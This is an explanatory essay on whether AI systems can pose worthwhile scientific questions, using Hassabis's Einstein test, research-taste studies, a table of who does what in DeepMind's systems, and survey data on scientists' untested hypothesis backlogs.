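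If each pair counts once, the best model got about 55 right, only nine more than expected from guessing. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Models were already solving open problems in mathematics when the study appeared in August 2026, so a model may be good at mathematics without having good taste.

The test is a limited measure of good questions because nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful results, only which ones the experts preferred. Experts sometimes reject ideas that later prove important. Still, a model that can't reliably identify the better of two finished proposals is unlikely to choose well among thousands of vague possibilities.

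*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with what researchers went on to do, so it does not rely only on preferences. Six language models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

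This result runs against Hassabis's view that coming up with the question is the hardest part, since the models did better at finding directions than at deciding what to do about them. But directions that many researchers already follow are easy to find in their papers. The comparison also counts a question as a miss if no human pursued it, even if the question was brilliant.

Blind reviews by experts helped settle whether such overlooked questions were common. The experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models' most unusual ideas seem to have been mostly weak.

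### Attempts at the Einstein test

An advantage of testing AI on past discoveries is that examiners already know which ideas turned out to matter. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a test similar to Hassabis's. An AI system would try to rediscover a known breakthrough and could request experiments, but the examiners would provide results only for those that were possible at the time.

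Several groups have trained models only on old texts, as such a test requires. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares five of these models. The last column shows which of Hassabis's two versions of the test each model's cutoff allows. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model.

| Model | Size | Last year of text | Which discovery it could be tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
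| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | Either, but it lacks decades of relevant physics |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 | Either |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | Either |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | General relativity only |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | Neither, because both theories were already in print |

The comparison measures how well each model predicts text from before and after its cutoff, not whether it can make discoveries. TypewriterLM needs 1.235 bits per byte of earlier text and 1.604 per byte of later text, so later text is about 30% harder for it to predict. One would expect this gap if the model hasn't read the later texts, though its training data could still include a few.

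Talkie's developers name the relativity question as a research aim, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Their model is the largest of the five, but they would need another with an earlier cutoff. The models with early enough cutoffs for the test are tiny by current standards, so a failure would reveal little about whether a larger model could succeed.

Another approach is to use a modern model and disguise the history, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model pairs of explanations for a puzzling result and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the subject, as Einstein did when he dropped the ether that Lorentz had kept. Three pairs came from real episodes in science, and the researchers made up the other two.

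The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when the pairs had their real names. After the researchers renamed everything, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the model had relied on memorized history and had no general ability to recognize a deep reinterpretation.

On the relativity pair, the model chose correctly every time, even with the names removed, because it could recognize the theory from one expression in its algebra. On the other four disguised pairs, it was right in only 17 of 48 trials. Relativity may be the best-known example of a leap, but its fame makes it a poor test for any model that has read modern physics. The model was also small and was choosing between two ready-made explanations, so the result can't establish what the leading systems of late 2026 would do.

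### Wolf's argument and the replies to it

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that the way developers train and test models makes them good at answering questions but bad at asking them. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he compares them to excellent students, who learn to give answers their teachers already know. He says a great scientist has to ask whether everyone is wrong about something, often with little evidence. Wolf expects current methods to produce "yes-men on servers", and he wants tests that reward a model for challenging what it learned.

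Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of general relativity. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he divides reasoning into three kinds. Induction finds patterns in data and deduction derives consequences from assumptions, and he thinks AI is mastering both. Abduction invents a new explanation, and he argues that language models have no mechanism for it. Einstein had very little data pointing to a new theory of gravity, so a system that learns by compressing large amounts of data would have had little to work with. Zahavy wrote for himself, not the company, and has since said that larger versions of current systems may prove him wrong.

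One reply is that hardly any human scientists would pass either. Most spend their careers on questions that grow out of earlier work, and science advances largely through these. The AI co-mathematician already produces a few such questions. This is a fair defense of AI's usefulness, but anyone who makes it accepts Wolf's point about the rare questions that change a field.

The proofs of 2026 are a better reply. A model that only repeated what experts believed could not have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, because the experts had no proof and disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. Training had evidently left the model able to depart from accepted ideas when doing so led to a proof that a computer could check.

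No program can check whether a question is worth asking. Mathematicians needed decades of work to appreciate how much depended on Riemann's question. Rewarding a model for proposing questions that later papers take up, much as *IdeaTaste* scores its proposals, would train it to predict what researchers were about to do anyway, which is the tendency Wolf wants to change.

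## Who does what in each system, and whether the forecast needs more autonomy

A person chooses the questions for each of Google DeepMind's systems, so the company has not had to teach the systems which questions are worth asking. The table shows who makes the decisions at each of the six research steps. "Both" means the person and the machine each make choices that affect the result. Aletheia, the proof-writing agent, represents the newer systems.

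| System | Choose the question | Propose hypotheses | Define success | Search for candidates | Test against the world | Judge and decide what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Person | Person | Person | Machine | Person | Person |
| Co-Scientist | Person | Machine | Both | Both | Person | Person |
| AlphaEvolve | Person | Both | Person | Machine | Both | Both |
| Isomorphic Labs | Person | Person | Person | Both | Person | Person |
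| Aletheia | Person | Machine | Person | Machine | Both | Both |

Some of these entries are close calls. Co-Scientist shares the search with people because it cut the leukemia list to 30 ideas and oncologists then cut it to five. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can determine whether spheres overlap, but engineers had to test the system's scheduling formula on Google's real machines. For Aletheia, the test is a proof check, which the agent does first and people then repeat. The Isomorphic row is the least certain because it relies on the company's own account of its work.

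In every row, people choose the question and the system does at least part of the search. The system's share of the work is largest where checking is quick. A computer can check an arrangement of spheres almost at once, so AlphaEvolve can try thousands of programs between one human decision and the next. In Co-Scientist's drug-combination tests, researchers had to expose leukemia cells to the drugs for 72 to 96 hours before measuring the effect, and a clinical trial takes years.

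A machine can correct its own mistakes when its results are easy to check, which may explain the pattern. But Hassabis also looks for problems with a clear objective, so the table partly reflects which problems his laboratory chose to work on. That makes it weaker evidence about what AI could do on other problems.

Some scientists already ask AI for help with the first step. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring a new direction often asked the AI what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually asked it to refine or evaluate that question. All of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Because they could reject any suggestion, a person still made the final choice.

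### Whether a "novel" hypothesis is a new idea

The table lists proposing hypotheses as Co-Scientist's role, but Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI could not yet come up with a hypothesis "that has not been thought of before". Google had announced Co-Scientist two months earlier as a system for producing "demonstrably novel" hypotheses, and Hassabis co-wrote the 2026 paper about it.

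The author lists make the conflict less direct. *Towards an AI co-scientist*, the February 2025 version of the paper by Gottweis and colleagues, uses the phrase "demonstrably novel". Its authors include Pushmeet Kohli but not Hassabis. Hassabis is an author of the *Nature* version, which came out 13 months after the interview.

There is little sign that he changed his mind in between. In the conversation with Manyika, published in early 2026, he said that "conjectures and hypotheses" would come from human experts for the next decade or so. The *Nature* paper, published within months of that conversation, describes producing "novel hypotheses, conjectures, and research plans" as a key objective of Co-Scientist.

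The paper's standard for novelty is modest. Experts gave the highest novelty scores to hypotheses that, as far as they knew, nobody had published in any form, and lower scores to small changes to existing proposals. A hypothesis can meet this standard by combining a known target with a drug nobody has tried against it.

Gottweis and colleagues call KIRA6 a "completely novel" candidate for leukemia, but Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea as only moderately novel. Other researchers had already explored blocking the enzyme IRE1α in this leukemia, though not with KIRA6. Co-Scientist also relies on open-access papers and may miss earlier work behind a paywall, which limits how well it can show that an idea is new.

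A hypothesis can also be new but worthless. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a study in which scientists were asked to rate hypotheses separately for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. A random pairing of a drug and a disease would often score high on novelty and low on likelihood.

Co-Scientist has not made the kind of leap that the Einstein test requires. But on *60 Minutes* Hassabis ruled out any hypothesis that nobody had thought of before, and using KIRA6 to treat leukemia seems to be one. His statement was too strong as worded, but defensible if he meant a conceptual leap.

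### Whether the forecast contradicts the design

In the same interview, Hassabis predicted that disease might end within about a decade and said that AI could not ask new questions. These statements would conflict if ending disease by 2035 required AI that directs research itself. That would be true only if human scientists were too slow at finding the right questions and only an autonomous system could find them in time.

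The best argument for this comes from Hassabis himself, who calls asking the right question the hardest part of science. If AI speeds up only the other parts, the hardest one will still move at human speed. Researchers don't know what causes many diseases, and they would have to find productive questions about thousands of diseases in ten years. *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) summarizes the researcher Anna Greka's argument that identifying targets is still the step that limits the pace of drug discovery.

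But Greka's solution doesn't need an autonomous system. She wants to train models on huge sets of cell data to predict how any human cell will respond to a change. Such a model could suggest targets the way AlphaFold predicts structures, without choosing a research goal. Drug discovery may therefore need more capable AI to find targets, but not more autonomy.

More autonomy could even make the search worse. Bäuerle and colleagues argue that agents without human direction struggle when successes are rare and spend effort on irrelevant possibilities. Successes are rare in drug research too, but the team's evidence comes from mathematicians using a system it built to be steered, so it may not apply to every agent.

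The forecast was also about curing diseases "with the help of AI", so it allows for people to direct the work. It would conflict with the human-supervised design only if people with AI tools could not find the questions fast enough, and nobody has shown that they can't.

### Whether people with better tools could be enough

Medicine has already posed many of its largest questions, and it doesn't take an Einstein to suggest looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. On this interpretation, scientists would keep choosing what to study, and AI would speed up their work enough to fulfill the forecast. They would have to turn each disease into questions they can answer, and the resulting treatments would have to get through trials in time.

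Hassabis told Manyika that AI tools would make human experts "maybe ten times or one hundred times more" efficient. He also said that the hypotheses would still come from people, so his prediction fits this interpretation well. His wish that specialized systems had been curing diseases while researchers built AGI more slowly also fits.

Some researchers would prefer to keep AI in a supporting role for safety reasons. Manyika describes a proposal by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but not pursue goals of its own. If it worked, scientists could have a very capable assistant without giving it much autonomy.

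The liver fibrosis project tested how useful such help is. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs based on his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. The leukemia tests lacked this kind of comparison, but this one covered only five drugs. If all five had been equally likely to work, both successes would have been among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time.

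It is also doubtful that researchers already know which medical questions to ask. They had the goal of curing leukemia, for example, but still had to think of asking whether leukemia cells could mature instead of dying.

Current gains are also far below tenfold. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research.

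Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33 hours, a gain of about 21% in output per hour. A tenfold gain would mean finishing the week's work in four hours. Gains on particular tasks, such as finding a protein's shape with AlphaFold, are much larger than the average, and the tools are improving quickly. But a scientist who finishes one task a hundred times faster may still spend most of the week on other tasks.

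MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), published six months before the survey, describes the group as "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of the gains that Hassabis and other AI leaders predict. The group agrees with them that AI will transform science. The survey's findings are consistent with that position, since they show a real benefit that is far too small to end disease in a decade.

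### Whether the forecast assumes AGI

If AGI arrives within the decade, the limits of today's systems may not matter much. The forecast would then depend on AGI finding the causes of diseases that people have failed to explain. AGI would have to arrive early enough for doctors to test its treatments and be capable of the leaps that Hassabis expects.

The *60 Minutes* interview gives some support for this, because Hassabis also said in it that AGI was five to ten years away. He has since become more confident. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said in May that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. In a transcript posted by Versolexis, he tells the interviewer Harry Stebbings there is "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are another reason not to assume that today's limits will last.

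However, when Hassabis made the forecast, his range for AGI and the decade he gave for curing disease both ended in 2035. If AGI arrived that year, it would have no time to cure anything by the deadline. Even if it arrived in 2030, the remaining five years would be less than half the average time for trials and review, so it would have to make testing much faster as well as find the cures.

Hassabis has not said publicly that the disease forecast depends on AGI, and his comments about specialized systems suggest that at least some cures don't require it. He has also said that the world would be in "uncharted territory" once AGI arrives, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. If so, nobody has much basis for estimating how long AGI would take to end disease.

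Hassabis's statements about disease fit best with people using better tools. His timetable is harder to explain that way, because today's tools save scientists far too little time. AGI is the only thing he has described that might save enough, and even AGI would have to deal with the slow pace of testing.

### More ideas than scientists can test

Many scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test. In the survey of 637 people by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, with a margin of error of about four points.

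The respondents may not represent scientists in general. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The answers are also the scientists' own estimates, and a backlog can grow for reasons other than AI, such as a loss of staff or funding. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, as one would expect if AI had sped up the earlier stages.

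Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its work. Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its outputs. For someone who saves seven hours, that means more than an hour and 45 minutes of checking. In biology, checking may require running the experiment.

Google DeepMind has described the problem in two ways. When it launched Co-Scientist for individual researchers in May 2026, it called the search for breakthrough ideas "a significant bottleneck" (*Co-Scientist*, 2026). Two months later, *Conjecture Machines* emphasized testing and said most scientists had "no shortage of ideas". Both can be true, because a laboratory may have hundreds of ideas but very few good ones, and then it needs a way to tell which ones are good.

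A simple calculation shows when extra ideas help. Suppose that one idea in ten is right and that a laboratory can run ten tests a year. The columns give the chooser's skill, measured as the chance of picking the right idea from a pair with only one right idea. The 60% and 77% are the TASTE study's figures for the best model and for a human, although that study measured agreement with experts rather than whether ideas worked. The calculation assumes that the chooser's scores for right and wrong ideas follow bell curves of the same width.

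| Ideas and tests per year | Successes when choosing at random | Successes at 60% skill | Successes at 77% skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ideas, 10 tests | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 200 ideas, 10 tests | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 200 ideas, 20 tests | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

Having ten times as many ideas raises the number of successes from 1.6 to 4.2 in a laboratory that chooses well, but doesn't help one that chooses at random. Doubling the number of tests helps at every level of skill. The extra ideas in this example are as good as the first 20, which may be too generous an assumption, since experts rated AI proposals below human ones in the *IdeaTaste* study.

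More autonomy in proposing ideas would therefore help most if AI also got better at choosing among them. Codreanu is optimistic about this, and *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that he imagines AI scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how much each should count. A cheap test of a minor idea might score above an expensive test of one that could explain Alzheimer's disease. Codreanu also told Gamble that the survey had not measured the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog.

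AI could also make each experiment more informative. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit how fast research moves, AI can check competing hypotheses against far more past results than any one researcher could. A team could then choose an experiment that rules out five explanations at once instead of testing each separately.

Automation could help laboratories run more tests, and connecting Co-Scientist to robots would give it more autonomy in testing, where capacity is short. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder. Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories but acknowledges that they are expensive and suit only some fields. Cells also take time to grow, whether a person or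 a robot runs the experiment.

Generating hypotheses faster saves little of the total time in drug development. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Co-Scientist and the similar system Robin did in hours what would typically take a research team weeks or months. Saving three months would cut only about 2% from the 10.5 years that clinical trials and review take on average. A system that made better choices about which drugs to test in people would save much more time, because most drugs that enter trials fail.

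Scientists may also be using AI to choose easier questions. Most survey respondents said AI had made their fields more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to Gamble. Manyika cites similar evidence from an analysis by Qianyue Hao and colleagues of more than 40 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI narrowed the range of topics studied across science, because it works best where data is plentiful. A more autonomous system that learned from the same papers might strengthen this tendency. That would be a particular problem for a plan to cure all diseases, since many rare ones have too few patients to produce much data.
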